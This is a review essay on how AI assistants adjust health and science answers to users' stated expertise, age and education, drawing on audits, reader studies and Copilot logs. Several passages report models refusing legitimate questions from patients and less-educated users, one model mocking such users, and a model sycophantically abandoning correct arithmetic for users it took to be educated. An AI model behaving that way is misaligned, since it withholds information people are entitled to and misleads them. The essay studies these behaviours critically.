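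The same answer shows that the expert personas differ from the novices in more than knowledge. The pulmonologist is hiding a smoking habit and the pharmacist has never managed to quit, and both details change what the person needs help with. The 16-year-old expert volunteers at a cessation clinic and never mentions smoking before asking how to quit. A model could have been responding to the secrecy, the failed attempts or the job. Yousefi and colleagues therefore treat the personas as twelve scenarios and don't claim that expertise caused the differences. A better test would keep the smoker and their history the same and add only a sentence about what they know.

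The other weakness is that the audit scores facts by matching text. An answer gets the same point for recommending varenicline, warning against it or describing it wrongly, and nobody checked the fact scores against human readers. The audit is still good evidence that these models change which facts they include in their answers, not just their length or style, when users describe themselves differently, but it can't show that the changes make the answers better.

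### Audits in which the novice gets less

Two other audits of health advice found the opposite pattern. Kaur, Ayad and colleagues (2025), in *Who's Asking?*, took 5,107 questions from an online community for people recovering from opioid addiction. They had a model rewrite each question as a patient, a caregiver and a practitioner might ask it, then gave the rewritten questions to five models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

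The researchers scored each answer for "knowledge" (how much guidance it contained), emotional support and readability, and compared it with the answer to the same question asked without a role. Answers to patients scored 15% lower on knowledge and answers to caregivers 23% lower, but both were more supportive and easier to read. Answers to practitioners scored about the same on knowledge as those without a role. The models refused 15% of patients' questions, compared with 8% of questions without a role and 5% of practitioners'. One small model, Llama 3.1 8B, refused 38% of patients' questions.

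Practitioners got more than patients here, whereas experts got less than novices in the smoking audit, probably partly because they were asking for different purposes. The practitioners in Kaur and colleagues' study ask as professionals who treat other people, so they want clinical detail. The pulmonologist and the pharmacist are asking for themselves. The two studies also measure different things, since a classifier that detects guidance in general can count material outside a list of seven facts.

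Xu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *MIRA*, avoided some of the problems with the personas by changing only the wording of the question. They took 60 low-risk medical topics and wrote each question in English and Chinese, formally and colloquially, and with and without medical terminology and clear structure. With three openings and three framings, this came to 4,320 prompts, which they gave to five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. A language model compared each answer with a checklist for the topic and scored it from 1 to 5, with higher scores for answers that left out more. On a sample of 230 answers, its scores were identical to human scores about 80% of the time and almost never differed by more than one point.

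Questions in less technical, less structured language got less complete answers from all five models. The average drop was small, at 0.12 points on the main scale, and the gap between the best and worst models was nearly seven times as large. Colloquial phrasing by itself made almost no difference to completeness. Medically trained reviewers found no factual errors in the sample, so the problem was missing information.

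However, someone who words a question more plainly may be asking for less. One of the 60 topics is how the cells that break down bone become more active after menopause. Someone who asks in everyday words why bones get weaker with age hasn't clearly asked about those cells, but a checklist written for the topic might still require the answer to mention them. Xu and colleagues didn't test whether the shorter list of facts left any reader worse informed, and they acknowledge that they can't say at what point a loss of information starts to matter.

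The results of these audits also depend on how the model learns who the user is. In *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results*, Weeber, Neplenbroek and colleagues (2026) conveyed users' gender, ethnicity or age to seven models in six ways, including names, explicit statements and past conversations. The differences between groups varied with the method and were larger with explicit statements than with subtler cues. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (2026) reports similar inconsistencies across names, dialect, past conversations and explicit labels.

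Neither study covered expertise, but their warning probably applies to it. Few people begin a question with "I'm a 40-year-old pulmonologist", and a model that infers expertise from the vocabulary may leave out less than one that is told about it directly.

### Stated education and wrong answers

Researchers had earlier studied whether users who seem less educated get less accurate answers. This is a different problem from getting too little information, because an answer of any length can be correct or wrong.

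Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2026), in *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, tested GPT-4, Llama 3 8B and Claude 3 Opus, all from 2024 or earlier. They placed a short biography of the user before multiple-choice questions from SciQ, a set of school-level science questions, and TruthfulQA, which targets common misconceptions. In one experiment, the biographies in each pair described the same hobbies in similar language and differed only in education. These are the percentages of SciQ questions each model answered correctly.

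| Model | No biography | US, more educated | US, less educated | Iran, more educated | Iran, less educated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 96.2 | 95.4 | 96.2 | 96.0 | 95.4 |
| Llama 3 8B | 88.7 | 67.4 | 74.3 | 77.0 | 66.0 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 95.6 | 94.1 | 91.7 | 94.8 | 69.3 |

GPT-4 barely changed. Claude 3 Opus lost a few points for the less-educated American and about 26 for the less-educated Iranian. Llama did badly whenever there was a biography and was worse for the more-educated American than for the less-educated one, so its problem seems to have been the extra text as much as the education. (With other biographies of less-educated users, GPT-4 did lose two or three points on SciQ.)

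Some of Claude's missing points were refusals, which counted the same as wrong answers, so the accuracy figures include some cases where it said too little. Across the experiments, it declined 10.9% of questions from less-educated foreign users, compared with 3.6% of questions asked without a biography. In some refusals it told the user that, given their background, it didn't want to mislead them, yet it answered the same question correctly for someone else. It was also condescending or mocking in about 44% of its refusals to less-educated users, sometimes imitating broken English.

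Later tests on other models have mostly found smaller gaps. In *Identity-Robust Language Model Generation via Content Integrity Preservation*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested Llama 3.3 70B on TruthfulQA with 18 one-line user identities, such as "high school", "PhD" and "unemployed". Accuracy differed by at most 3.8 percentage points between identities. They also trained a simple classifier to predict from the model's internal activity whether a statement was true, and it was right 86% to 87% of the time for every identity. The model evidently had the same information available for each identity but didn't always use it in the answer.

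The gap may be smaller partly because one line is a weaker cue than a whole biography. But it wasn't small everywhere. On MMLU-Pro, gpt-oss-20B's accuracy for a given identity differed from its overall mean by about 4.5 points on average.

Poole-Dayan and colleagues also studied the effect of poor English, and newer work has found the same effect. In *Lost in Translation*, Zhou, Lin and Jurgens (2026) rewrote real requests for writing help at different levels of fluency and gave them to 34 open-weight models. The models mirrored users' weaker vocabulary and organization, though not their spelling mistakes, and gave substantially worse answers to the least fluent requests than to the most fluent ones.

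A model can also be less accurate when the user seems educated. *Llama will abandon a correct answer if it thinks you're educated*, a forum post, reports an experiment that altered the internal activity of Llama 2 13B so that it treated the user as more or less educated. For 1,000 simple arithmetic problems that the model had solved correctly, the user insisted on a wrong answer without giving a reason. Llama accepted the wrong answer 62% of the time without the alteration, 97% when made to treat the user as educated, and 39% when made to treat them as uneducated. This is one old model on one task, but it illustrates a danger of relying on a user's expertise when the model could check the arithmetic itself.

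### Drug names for teenagers

In the smoking audit, answers differed most by age. Every model mentioned prescription drugs least often to 16-year-olds, 32 to 67 percentage points less often than to the age group that saw them mentioned most. GPT-5.5 mentioned them in 22% of its answers to 16-year-olds and 88% of its answers to 40- and 68-year-olds.

Treating teenagers differently has a clinical basis. In *Primary Care Interventions for Prevention and Cessation of Tobacco Use* (2020), the US Preventive Services Task Force, an expert panel, found too little evidence to recommend for or against treatments to help under-18s quit tobacco. US regulators had approved no medication for them. Corsello, Di Cicco and colleagues take a similar position in *Smoking cessation in adolescents and effective strategies* (2026), written for Italian paediatricians, but would consider nicotine replacement under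 a specialist for more seriously dependent teenagers.

Yousefi and colleagues reply that a lack of evidence isn't evidence of harm, and that an assistant can name a drug and explain why it isn't a usual treatment at 16. That seems right, especially as a teenager can easily find the name elsewhere without the explanation. They also cite a recent trial of varenicline in people aged 16 to 25 and say their teenage persona belongs to the population it studied. The review *Vaping cessation interventions* reports that the drug greatly improved the odds of giving up vaping in that trial. But the teenage novice in the audit both vapes and smokes, and according to the review, the result may not apply to people who do both.

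The program couldn't distinguish an assistant that withheld the drugs' names from one that sensibly didn't recommend the drugs. It showed only that teenagers were much less likely to see the names.

### A floor under the facts

The extra instructions in the audit set what Yousefi and colleagues call a factual floor, a fixed set of facts that every user should get when relevant, however much the tone and detail vary. The instructions required the models to name the nicotine replacement options and the prescription drugs, and to mention withdrawal symptoms, behavioural support and health risks. They also barred the models from leaving out drug names because a user seemed young, sending people to an authority instead of answering, or writing less for someone who seemed young or inexpert. For pregnant users, the models had to recommend a healthcare provider instead of the drugs.

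The table gives the results before and after. The fact scores leave out the pregnancy question, and the other columns include it.

| Model | Words | Facts out of 7 | Answers to teenagers that name prescription drugs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 194 → 248 | 4.10 → 4.66 | 57% → 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 199 → 350 | 3.71 → 5.08 | 50% → 97% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1,117 → 456 | 5.01 → 5.14 | 47% → 93% |
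| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1,123 → 597 | 4.41 → 5.77 | 15% → 87% |
| GPT-5.5 | 453 → 347 | 4.86 → 6.05 | 22% → 83% |
| Grok 4.3 | 622 → 296 | 6.14 → 5.53 | 55% → 75% |

The number of facts rose partly because the instructions name five of the seven things that the program counts. More surprisingly, Gemini 2.5 Flash's answers became 59% shorter and kept all their facts, while Gemini 2.5 Pro's became almost half as long and gained more than one fact. The 500 to 650 words they lost weren't needed to state these facts. The Claude models had given the shortest answers, and they needed more words to include the facts.

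Grok is the only model that lost facts, and Yousefi and colleagues attribute most of the loss to their instructions, which banned methods without good evidence. Mentions of going cold turkey fell from 56% of its answers to 4%, which accounts for 0.52 of the 0.61 points it lost. The drop in mentions of health risks, from 83% of answers to 63%, is a real problem because the instructions asked for them. The researchers think Grok compressed its answers too far.

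Grok's 75% for teenagers is also better than it looks. On the pregnancy question, Grok almost stopped naming prescription drugs, as the researchers intended, and judging by its overall rates, it named them in nearly every answer to the other three questions. The other five models mostly kept naming the drugs to pregnant users but warned against them, and the program counted those warnings as mentions.

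The floor reduced differences between age groups more reliably than differences between novices and experts. The gap between age groups in naming prescription drugs shrank to 10 points or less in all six models, but the gap in facts between novices and experts narrowed in only three of the five models that had one.

Xu and colleagues tried a similar prompt, which told models to keep the medical content the same and adapt only the language. Four of the five models gave more complete answers. Claude Sonnet 4.6 improved most, from 2.32 to 2.14 on a scale where lower is better, while DeepSeek V4 Pro got slightly worse, from 2.16 to 2.21. These scores are averages over all the wordings, so an improvement doesn't mean the gap between plain and technical questions closed.

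Zhang and colleagues use a stricter method, in which a system deletes any part of the user's identity that it judges irrelevant to the question, answers the anonymous version, and only then adjusts the style, checking that the meaning hasn't changed. This removed 57% to 89% of the variation between identities, depending on the test, whereas telling models to ignore identity had inconsistent effects. But if the system deletes "I'm a pulmonologist" as irrelevant, it can no longer leave out what a pulmonologist already knows.

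### How much belongs in the floor

Yousefi and colleagues argue that an assistant should vary "the wrapping, not the contents" when the medical guidance is the same for two people. The best argument for this is that readers can't notice what is missing, as with the medicine and alcohol. *Same Verdict, Different Reasons* (2026), a study of medical chatbots, gives a similar example of an omitted drug interaction. A claim to be an expert is also only a rough guide to what someone knows. In the typing study by Park and colleagues, participants revised their ratings of their own expertise up or down within a single session as they grew familiar with a topic or ran into unfamiliar concepts.

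The case for full tailoring is that repeating the basics wastes an expert's time and can crowd out what they need. In the typing study, participants at every level of expertise, including novices, were more satisfied with tailored answers. But satisfaction is weak evidence against setting a minimum that every answer should include, because people can be happy with an answer that omits something important. Studies with real readers are needed to test whether tailored explanations teach them more.

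The burden a floor places on an expert depends on how much it contains. With the floor in place, Claude Sonnet told the pulmonologist it would be direct because they knew the literature, then listed the main treatments in about a sentence. An expert can read that in a few seconds, and it might prompt them to consider taking a drug they had only ever prescribed. The same instructions also require telling a lung specialist about the health risks of smoking, which is much harder to justify.

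A sensible floor would therefore contain only facts like the warning about alcohol, and everything else could depend on the reader. Yousefi and colleagues accept that the floor would have to vary with anything about the reader that changes the medical advice, such as age or pregnancy.

Someone still has to decide which facts those are, and even careful judges disagree. In one case from *Same Verdict, Different Reasons*, a clinician and a language model both rated an answer about exercise incomplete, but they identified entirely different omissions. The clinician noted the lack of a warning about weights that could fall on the abdomen, while the model listed advice on when to seek help and on conditions such as pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy. A minimum set of facts based on either one's list would have left out the other's warnings.

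## Reader studies: whether tailored explanations teach anything new

Research on learning suggests that experts can't simply skip what they already know, and that superfluous facts can do more harm than wasting a little time. An explanation that helps beginners can leave more knowledgeable people worse off than no explanation at all. Sweller, Ayres and colleagues (2003) named this pattern in *The expertise reversal effect*.

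### When an explanation gets in the way

In an early demonstration, *Levels of Expertise and Instructional Design* (1998), Kalyuga, Chandler and Sweller taught trainees with electrical wiring diagrams, some with built-in explanatory text and some without. All the trainees then went through the same intensive practice, and the researchers compared the two kinds of diagram again.

Kalyuga (2007), in *Expertise Reversal Effect and Its Implications for Learner-Tailored Instruction*, gives the results in standard deviations, a measure of how widely scores spread around their average. On a fault-finding test, novices with the text scored 1.89 standard deviations higher than novices without it. If the scores followed a bell curve, the average novice with the text beat about 97% of those without. After the training, people with the text scored 0.88 standard deviations lower, so the average person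 with only the diagram beat about 81% of those who also had the text. On a test of operation and troubleshooting, a gain of 1.67 turned into a loss of 0.44. (The groups were small, with 17 people in the novice comparison and 30 in the later one.)

Kalyuga's explanation depends on working memory, which can hold only a small amount of new material at once. The text tells novices what they don't know about the circuit. A trained person already knows what the text explains but still has to read it and match it to what they know, which uses up working memory they need for learning something new. Trained participants also rated the diagram alone as easier to process.

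The harm should be greatest when readers can't avoid the extra material. Kalyuga describes experiments that compared definitions printed directly above difficult words with a glossary at the end of the text. Fifth-graders understood the text better with the definitions above the words (by 0.30 standard deviations), while university students understood it better with the glossary (by 0.53). A glossary, which works much like a definition that opens when the reader clicks on it, suits people who rarely need it.

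Knowledgeable readers may also do better with less because overly explicit writing "prevents the audience from actively processing what we have to say", as McNamara and colleagues concluded (quoted in Editing Research's *How Less Clarity Could Improve Active Processing*, 2022). In their 1996 experiment, extra explanations in a science text helped readers who knew little about the subject. Readers who knew more did better without them on questions that required inference or problem solving, but both groups did better with the fuller version on questions answered directly in the text.

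If Kalyuga is right, an assistant should cut what the expert already knows. If McNamara and colleagues are right, it should also leave out some things the expert could work out. Those gaps may be good for a student, but someone who wants correct invoice totals would probably prefer to have everything spelled out.

### How general the effect is

Experts usually differ from novices in more than knowledge, so Rey and Fischer (2013), in *The expertise reversal effect concerning instructional explanations*, created "experts" by random assignment. They gave 93 students an introduction to statistical data analysis, with added examples and illustrations in the version for the "experts". The students then used a computer program with or without explanations. The expertise reversal effect appeared when students had to apply what they had learned to new problems, but not when they only had to remember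 it.

A 2025 meta-analysis by Tetzlaff and colleagues, which Learning and the Brain's *One Size Doesn't Fit All* summarizes for teachers, combined 60 studies with almost 6,000 participants. More support raised the scores of people with little prior knowledge by about 0.51 standard deviations and lowered the scores of people with a lot by about 0.43. Both effects are substantial, though much smaller than most of those for the wiring diagrams. They are also nearly equal, so they would almost cancel out in an evenly mixed audience. This is consistent with the earlier experiment on computer experts, whose partners learned about equally little whether the experts underestimated or overestimated them.

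However, "support" in this research means much more than additional facts. The studies in Kalyuga's review include worked solutions to problems, animated diagrams and restricted menus. There is less evidence on repeated content. The literature review *Two types of redundancy in multimedia learning* found only four studies for one of its central comparisons. Extra text may also have no effect. *Greater Cognitive Effort for Better Learning* describes a study in which a long explanation of an equation didn't help advanced students, who could understand the equation without it.

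Whether extra explanation helps also depends on how difficult the material is. Kalyuga describes a simulation of how gases behave, in which some pupils saw pictures alongside the numbers, such as a burner for temperature. When the simulation involved two quantities, the pictures helped pupils who knew little science and hindered those who knew more. When it involved three, the pictures helped both groups. Experts may therefore benefit from an explanation when the material is hard enough, so an assistant would sometimes be wrong to shorten its answers for them.

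### GPT-4's explanations for three kinds of reader

*ELI-Why* tested whether a language model's explanations suit their intended readers. The researchers had GPT-4 generate about 30,000 questions, such as "Why do leaves change color in the fall?", and kept 13,392. A 2023 version of GPT-4 then answered each question three times, for readers with an elementary-school education, a high-school education, and a PhD in the subject.

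In one study, people acting as educators judged which of the three levels each explanation suited, without knowing whom it was for. The study covered 400 questions, and three people judged each explanation, with the majority view taken as the answer. That answer matched the intended level for only about 50% of GPT-4's explanations, compared with about 33% for guessing. They thought most of the explanations were for high-school readers.

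For comparison, the researchers collected explanations from the web for 40 questions. *ELI-Why* calls the collectors lay people because they weren't experts in the subjects. They used research papers for graduates, blogs and general web pages for high-school readers, and a forum called Explain Like I'm Five for elementary readers. The judges matched 79% of these explanations to the right level. However, an extract from a research paper probably looks like one, which would make its level easy to guess.

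When GPT-4's explanations seemed much simpler than intended, the questions tended to resemble those on the Explain Like I'm Five forum. The researchers suggest that GPT-4 associated these questions with simple answers and couldn't easily change the level of its answers. If so, it was partly adapting to the question rather than to the reader.

The judges seem to have relied heavily on surface features. GPT-4 told high-school readers that the brain is folded to fit more neurons into the skull, like circuits on a chip. The judges rated this explanation as graduate level, and one cited the word "gyri" (the ridges of the brain). Of seven automatic measures, text length was the most closely associated with the judges' choices. The researchers expressed it as reading time, which they calculated by multiplying the number of characters by a constant.

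A second study asked readers whether they had learned anything. *ELI-Why* counts an explanation as informative for a reader if it introduces a concept that is new to them and connects with what they already know. Suppose someone with high-school physics asks why the sky is blue. They wouldn't understand an undefined term like "solar zenith angle", and they already know that sunlight scatters when it hits little bits of air.

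The researchers recruited adults with no formal qualifications, adults with a high-school education, and graduates in physics and psychology. Five people from each group considered each of 40 questions, starting with a randomly chosen version of the explanation. If it contained nothing new to them, they got the next harder one, and if the new material didn't connect with what they knew, they got the next easier one.

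*ELI-Why* reports that GPT-4's explanations were about 20% less informative than those the researchers had collected. It also describes the collected ones as 20% more informative, which is a slightly different figure. The best-educated readers got the least from GPT-4. Physics graduates found an explanation both informative and written for their level in only 19% of cases.

For this study, the researchers picked GPT-4 explanations that the judges in the first study had placed at the intended level. So even explanations judged suitable for graduates usually failed to inform the physics graduates. One psychology graduate described a graduate-level explanation of sleep, which covered how the brain clears waste and strengthens memories, as "common knowledge that I have heard many times".

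The result is partly due to the choice of questions. The researchers had removed any that lay people couldn't answer even with some outside help, such as why quantum entanglement is paradoxical, so a physicist may have had little left to learn. But the collected explanations did better on the same 40 questions, so the choice of questions can't be the whole reason. The 19% is a poor guide to current assistants because this version of GPT-4 is more than three years old.

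The definition of "informative" also leaves out what the reader needs. *ELI-Why* mentions an AI answer about why polar bears have white fur that also says their skin is black. Many readers wouldn't know that and could easily connect it with what they do know, so it would count as informative even though it doesn't help explain the white fur.

### Education is a poor guide to knowledge

*ELI-Why* uses a person's highest qualification as a proxy for what they know. Kalyuga defines expertise much more narrowly, as fluency in a specific kind of task, so even a preschool child can be an expert at folding paper. A degree is a much broader measure, and someone who has one can still be a novice in a particular subject, as the computer scientist was in quantum mechanics.

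Recruitment made the groups broader still. The "physics" graduates needed only a graduate degree in natural sciences, so the group could include a botanist. A master's degree was enough, though GPT-4 had written for someone with a PhD in the exact subject. The elementary-education group consisted of adults who had each completed at least 1,000 tasks on the recruitment site, and one of them had learned about yawning and empathy from psychology videos. The description given to GPT-4, "a basic american elementary school education", included none of these details.

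People also forget what they once studied. One participant with a high-school education had learned about DNA at school but no longer remembered why it forms a double helix, so an explanation of it counted as new. *Twelve Tips for Recognizing and Addressing the Adverse Effects of Medical Education* recommends that teachers assess medical students' stage of development instead of relying only on their year of study. An assistant that knows only someone's degree has even less information than a teacher who knows a student's year.

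### Letting readers choose the level

Readers could avoid this problem by choosing for themselves. Panigrahi and August (2026), in *Explain Like I'm 5 or Whatever I Choose*, built a chatbot with a slider that switches between five versions of each answer, from one for a college student to one for a senior researcher.

Sixteen people, mostly from universities and with technical backgrounds, used this chatbot and an ordinary one for 15 minutes each to explore scientific topics they had picked because they knew little about them. Thirteen liked the slider's flexibility, and 13 found the ordinary chatbot's answers inconsistent, sometimes with too much information or jargon and sometimes with too little. Seven had resorted to telling a chatbot what level they wanted. But 10 thought the five versions should differ more.

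Panigrahi and August then tested five models on 98 scientific questions. For each question, a model had to rewrite an expert's report at all five levels. The researchers measured three things:

- **Jargon:** the percentage of words that aren't on a list of 3,000 familiar ones.
- **Information:** the number of separate facts, as counted by GPT-4.1.
- **Length:** the number of characters.

A model succeeded on a measure only if the measure increased at each of the four steps from the simplest version to the most advanced. The table shows the percentage of questions on which each model succeeded.

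| Model | Jargon | Information | Length | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 5 | 32 | 98 | 3 |
| GPT-5 mini | 13 | 14 | 77 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 33 | 43 | 100 | 14 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 with thinking | 46 | 33 | 87 | 17 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 18 | 24 | 99 | 6 |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 with thinking did best on jargon, getting it right for 46% of questions, and got information right for 33%. Without thinking, it got information right for 43%, the highest information score of the five models. Every model lengthened the text far more reliably than it added facts. GPT-5 mini, which wrote the answers in the user study, never got all three measures right on the same question, which may be why people had trouble telling the versions apart.

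These scores are less bad than they seem. Five different values in random order would increase at every step only once in 120 times, though Panigrahi and August describe a 51% score on information, from a related test, as close to chance. Claude Sonnet 4.5 with thinking increased the number of facts at each step 76% to 80% of the time. Its total is only 33% because all four steps had to be right.

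The related test used more distinct audiences, from a child to an expert. This raised the same model's score on jargon from 46% to 80%, but its score on information, which reflects how many facts it chose to include, rose only from 33% to 41%.

But an expert may not need more facts. A senior researcher who asks about progress in trapping nanoparticles probably knows the basics. A model that left them out and described only the latest results might give the most useful answer of the five, yet it would fail on both length and information. The criterion makes more sense for the people in the user study, who were new to their topics. When they moved the slider down, all 16 wanted less jargon, 13 wanted less information and 12 wanted shorter text. The test is therefore reasonable for a complexity slider, but it can't show whether a model has adjusted an answer to what someone knows.

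### What a readability score leaves out

Earlier research relied on readability formulas. In *Know Your Audience*, Rooein, Cercas Curry and Hovy (2023) asked four models, including early versions of ChatGPT and GPT-3, to answer 100 science questions for readers of different ages and education levels. They scored the answers with the Flesch reading-ease formula, which uses the same two ratios as the Flesch–Kincaid grade but gives easier text a higher score. Only about 15% of the answers scored within the range recommended for their readers.

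ChatGPT's answers for children and for adults both averaged 17.01 on a readability formula, a score that suits college graduates. But a small language model that Rooein and colleagues trained to tell the two sets apart did so almost perfectly (0.95 on a scale where 1 is perfect), so the answers evidently differed in some way that the formula doesn't measure. This result doesn't show whether they differed in facts or only in tone, and the sorting failed for narrower age groups and school grades.

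The scores in *ELI-Why* changed with the reader, but not by much. GPT-4's explanations averaged 54 for elementary readers (the level of the last years of high school) and 35 for graduates (college level). Meanwhile, the average explanation grew from 4.6 sentences to 8.5.

A poor score can warn that the wording is too hard for a child, but a good score doesn't show that the content suits the reader, because the formula doesn't measure what the words mean. "Blue light scatters more than red light" and "Red light scatters more than blue light" get the same score, though only the first is true. The score can also change while the facts stay the same, as it did for the two sentences about one tenth in binary.

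Panigrahi and August left the formula out of their main results because earlier studies had found it unreliable. Counting facts is better because it measures content, but like idea density, it doesn't account for who is reading.

### What readers can't report

Asking readers is the most direct way to find out what was new to them, but they can be wrong about what they have learned. One participant in *ELI-Why* read that people yawn because they take in less oxygen when they are tired. This was new to the participant, who rated the explanation informative. The theory is popular but almost certainly false, since people yawn just as much when they breathe pure oxygen.

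Readers also can't tell at the time what they will remember or be able to use a week later. *ELI-Why* didn't test its readers afterwards, and Panigrahi and August asked people about their experience of the chatbots but didn't test what they had learned. Impressions are a poor substitute for a test, as they were in the earlier experiment on Quarto, black holes and sleep.

Even a test can miss the effect if it measures the wrong thing. Rey and Fischer would have found no reversal if they had tested only what students remembered. A good test for the beginner with the floating-point problem might be whether they can fix a faulty comparison in their own program a week later. For the specialist, it might be whether they can predict how another sum will round.

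Ratings are least useful for detecting omissions. *ELI-Why* asked readers whether the concepts in an explanation were new and made sense to them, but not what else they should have learned. Asking wouldn't have helped much, since readers couldn't have named a fact they didn't know was missing.

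## Records of real conversations: 25,000 Copilot exchanges

People in conversation logs asked their own questions, unlike the participants in most reader studies. But nobody tested what they learned, and most logs don't include the user's opinion of the answers, so analysts have to infer what users knew and whether they were satisfied.

*Speaking the Right Language* (Palta, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2025) studies 25,033 conversations from June 2024 with Bing Copilot, Microsoft's chatbot. The researchers started with a random sample of about 678,000 conversations in which both sides had at least two turns. From the English ones, they drew conversations on ten topics where they thought expertise mattered, which excluded travel, for example. Just over half of the conversations they drew were about creative writing or programming.

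### Who Copilot seemed to be talking to

GPT-4-Turbo rated each user's expertise on a five-level scale from novice to expert, using only the user's messages. Using only Copilot's messages, it also rated how expert Copilot appeared to be and how expert a user Copilot seemed to be addressing. The table gives the percentage of conversations at each level.

| Level | User | Copilot | User Copilot seemed to assume |
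|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | 63.9 | 17.3 | 25.7 |
| Beginner | 12.6 | 3.7 | 14.7 |
| Intermediate | 16.7 | 1.7 | 37.2 |
| Proficient | 5.2 | 34.9 | 21.3 |
| Expert | 1.6 | 42.4 | 1.1 |

About 64% of users were classified as novices, while Copilot was classified as proficient or expert in 77% of conversations. It ranked above its user in 80% of conversations, which Palta and colleagues consider reasonable, since an assistant needs to know more than its user to be worth asking. But Copilot seemed to assume that users knew too much in 57% of conversations, too little in 4%, and the right amount in 38%.

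It would be easy to conclude that Copilot paid no attention to its users. But if its assumptions had been completely unrelated to the users' levels, the totals in the table would still produce about 59% overestimates, 16% underestimates and 26% matches. Copilot did better than that, mainly by rarely assuming too little. (The topic could explain some of this, because both sides of a conversation about machine learning will tend to sound more advanced than both sides of one about films.)

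Copilot could underestimate only the 36% of users who weren't novices, because no rank is lower than novice. It underestimated about 12% of them, compared with 4% of all users.

Some of the users labelled novices may not have been novices. Inferring expertise from a few messages is hard, and GPT-4-Turbo had no "unknown" option. Its instructions described a novice as someone who may ask vague or general questions, so it might well have given that label to the specialist who types "0.1+0.2 wrong??". If Copilot then answered that specialist at the right level, the study would have recorded an overestimate.

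Three of the researchers checked the labels by reading both sides of 150 conversations. They found five levels too difficult to distinguish, so they used three, and agreed with a three-level version of the classifier at least 70% of the time. That agreement is less impressive for the users' side, where always choosing the lowest of the three levels might do about as well, because about three quarters of users were in the bottom two of the original five. The main results also depend on gaps along the five-level scale, which the human readers couldn't apply.

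Palta and colleagues then ran the classifier on 6,400 conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot logs, and got a similar spread of levels. They take this as a sign that the classifier generalizes. But they also note that WildChat mostly attracted developers and others connected with IT, who ought to look more expert than the general public using Copilot, at least on technical topics. The similar spread could therefore come partly from bias in the classifier.

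### How a model scored satisfaction

The satisfaction scores also came from a language model. Palta and colleagues used a method called SPUR, which Lin, Neville and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable User Satisfaction Estimation for Conversational Systems with Large Language Models*, had developed on Copilot and other chatbots. It works in three steps:

1. GPT-4 reads conversations in which the user clicked "like" or "dislike", and lists up to three ways in which the user showed satisfaction or dissatisfaction.
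2. It condenses these into ten signs of satisfaction, such as thanking the assistant, and ten of dissatisfaction, such as repeating a request.
3. For each new conversation, it decides which signs are present and gives each of those a score from 1 to 10. The overall score is the total for satisfaction minus the total for dissatisfaction, so it can run from −100 to 100.

On Copilot conversations, SPUR agreed with users' clicks 78% of the time. Always guessing the more common click would have been right 69.5% of the time, judging by two competing methods that gave every conversation the same label. SPUR is therefore better than guessing, but only modestly.

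A later test was much less favourable to SPUR. In *Personalized Turn-Level User Conversation Satisfaction Benchmark*, Wang, Guo and colleagues (2026) compared automatic scores with the ratings that 90 people had given to 6,474 individual replies. The correlation for a SPUR-style judge was only 0.13, where 1 is perfect agreement. The test put SPUR at a disadvantage because it used a small model, single replies instead of whole conversations, and planning tasks in Chinese. But a judge that also had a summary of each person's past ratings reached 0.36. Satisfaction evidently depends a good deal on the person, which a fixed list of signs can't account for.

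Palta and colleagues found that this satisfaction score fell when Copilot's level was below the user's. It became negative once the user was one level above Copilot and kept falling as the gap grew. This pattern explained about 11% of the variation in scores. Satisfaction was also lower when Copilot underestimated the user, but this explained only 3% of the variation.

The effect depended on how complex the task was. For complex tasks, which involve applying, analysing, evaluating or creating something, the correlation between the gap and satisfaction was −0.29. For simple tasks, which involve remembering or understanding, it was close to zero (−0.04). A basic answer may suit even an expert who only wants a date or a definition. But simple tasks may also attract few experts, which would leave few large gaps from which to detect an effect.

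### What counts as a novice's answer

These results are doubtful evidence that experts dislike simple explanations, because of how the study defined the assistant's level. GPT-4-Turbo judged Copilot by the same descriptions it used for people, in which a novice has little or no familiarity with the subject and may be vague or start from incorrect assumptions. By that standard, Copilot would be rated a novice for a muddled answer, but not for a good explanation in plain words.

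Copilot was at the beginner or intermediate level in only 5% of conversations, so when it ranked below its user, it was probably at the novice level in most cases. Some of the faults of a novice-level answer also lower the satisfaction score, since SPUR's signs of dissatisfaction on Copilot include generic or vague answers and errors that the user points out. A vague answer would therefore lower both Copilot's level and the satisfaction score, which would produce a correlation even if no expert minded reading the basics.

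Differences between topics could also produce one. Mathematics and logic was the only topic with a negative average score (−11, compared with about 20 for professional writing), and Palta and colleagues don't report adjusting for topic.

The labels also don't measure how much an answer adds to what the user knows. Copilot could spend three paragraphs explaining binary storage to the floating-point specialist before reaching the rule about ties, and still be labeled an expert. Palta and colleagues counted the users' words but not Copilot's, so the share of conversations in which it assumed too little (4%) isn't an estimate of how often it explained too much.

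### Do the two Microsoft studies agree about novices?

Palta and colleagues conclude that it is better for the assistant to be quite expert whatever the user's level. Microsoft's *Engagement, user expertise, and satisfaction* (2025) analyses Copilot conversations from August and September 2024. It reports that novices were the least satisfied users, however expert the assistant was, and that proficient and expert users were satisfied only when the assistant was at a similarly high level.

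The two studies agree about experts, but this isn't independent confirmation. Two researchers worked on both studies, which used the same five levels and a similar satisfaction score.

The two papers mostly make different comparisons involving novices. Palta and colleagues compare novices who got expert answers with novices who got worse ones, whereas Microsoft compares novices with everyone else. Suppose novices scored 2 with poor answers and 8 with expert ones, while other users scored 15 with expert ones. Novices would then be better off with an expert assistant but still less satisfied than other people. The practical implications still differ, because if novices are unhappy however expert the assistant is, making it more expert won't solve their problem.

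Novices may also have been attempting harder tasks by the time of the later sample. Microsoft found that the share of novices' chats involving complex tasks rose from 36% in January 2024 to 67% in August, and concluded that novices were learning and adapting quickly. But the classifier labels each chat separately, so the novices in August may not have been the same people as in January.

The scoring may also underestimate novices' satisfaction. SPUR treats follow-up questions, long conversations on several topics and polite corrections of the assistant as signs of satisfaction. People who know a subject are more likely to correct the assistant's mistakes about it, so a novice who is just as satisfied could get a lower score.

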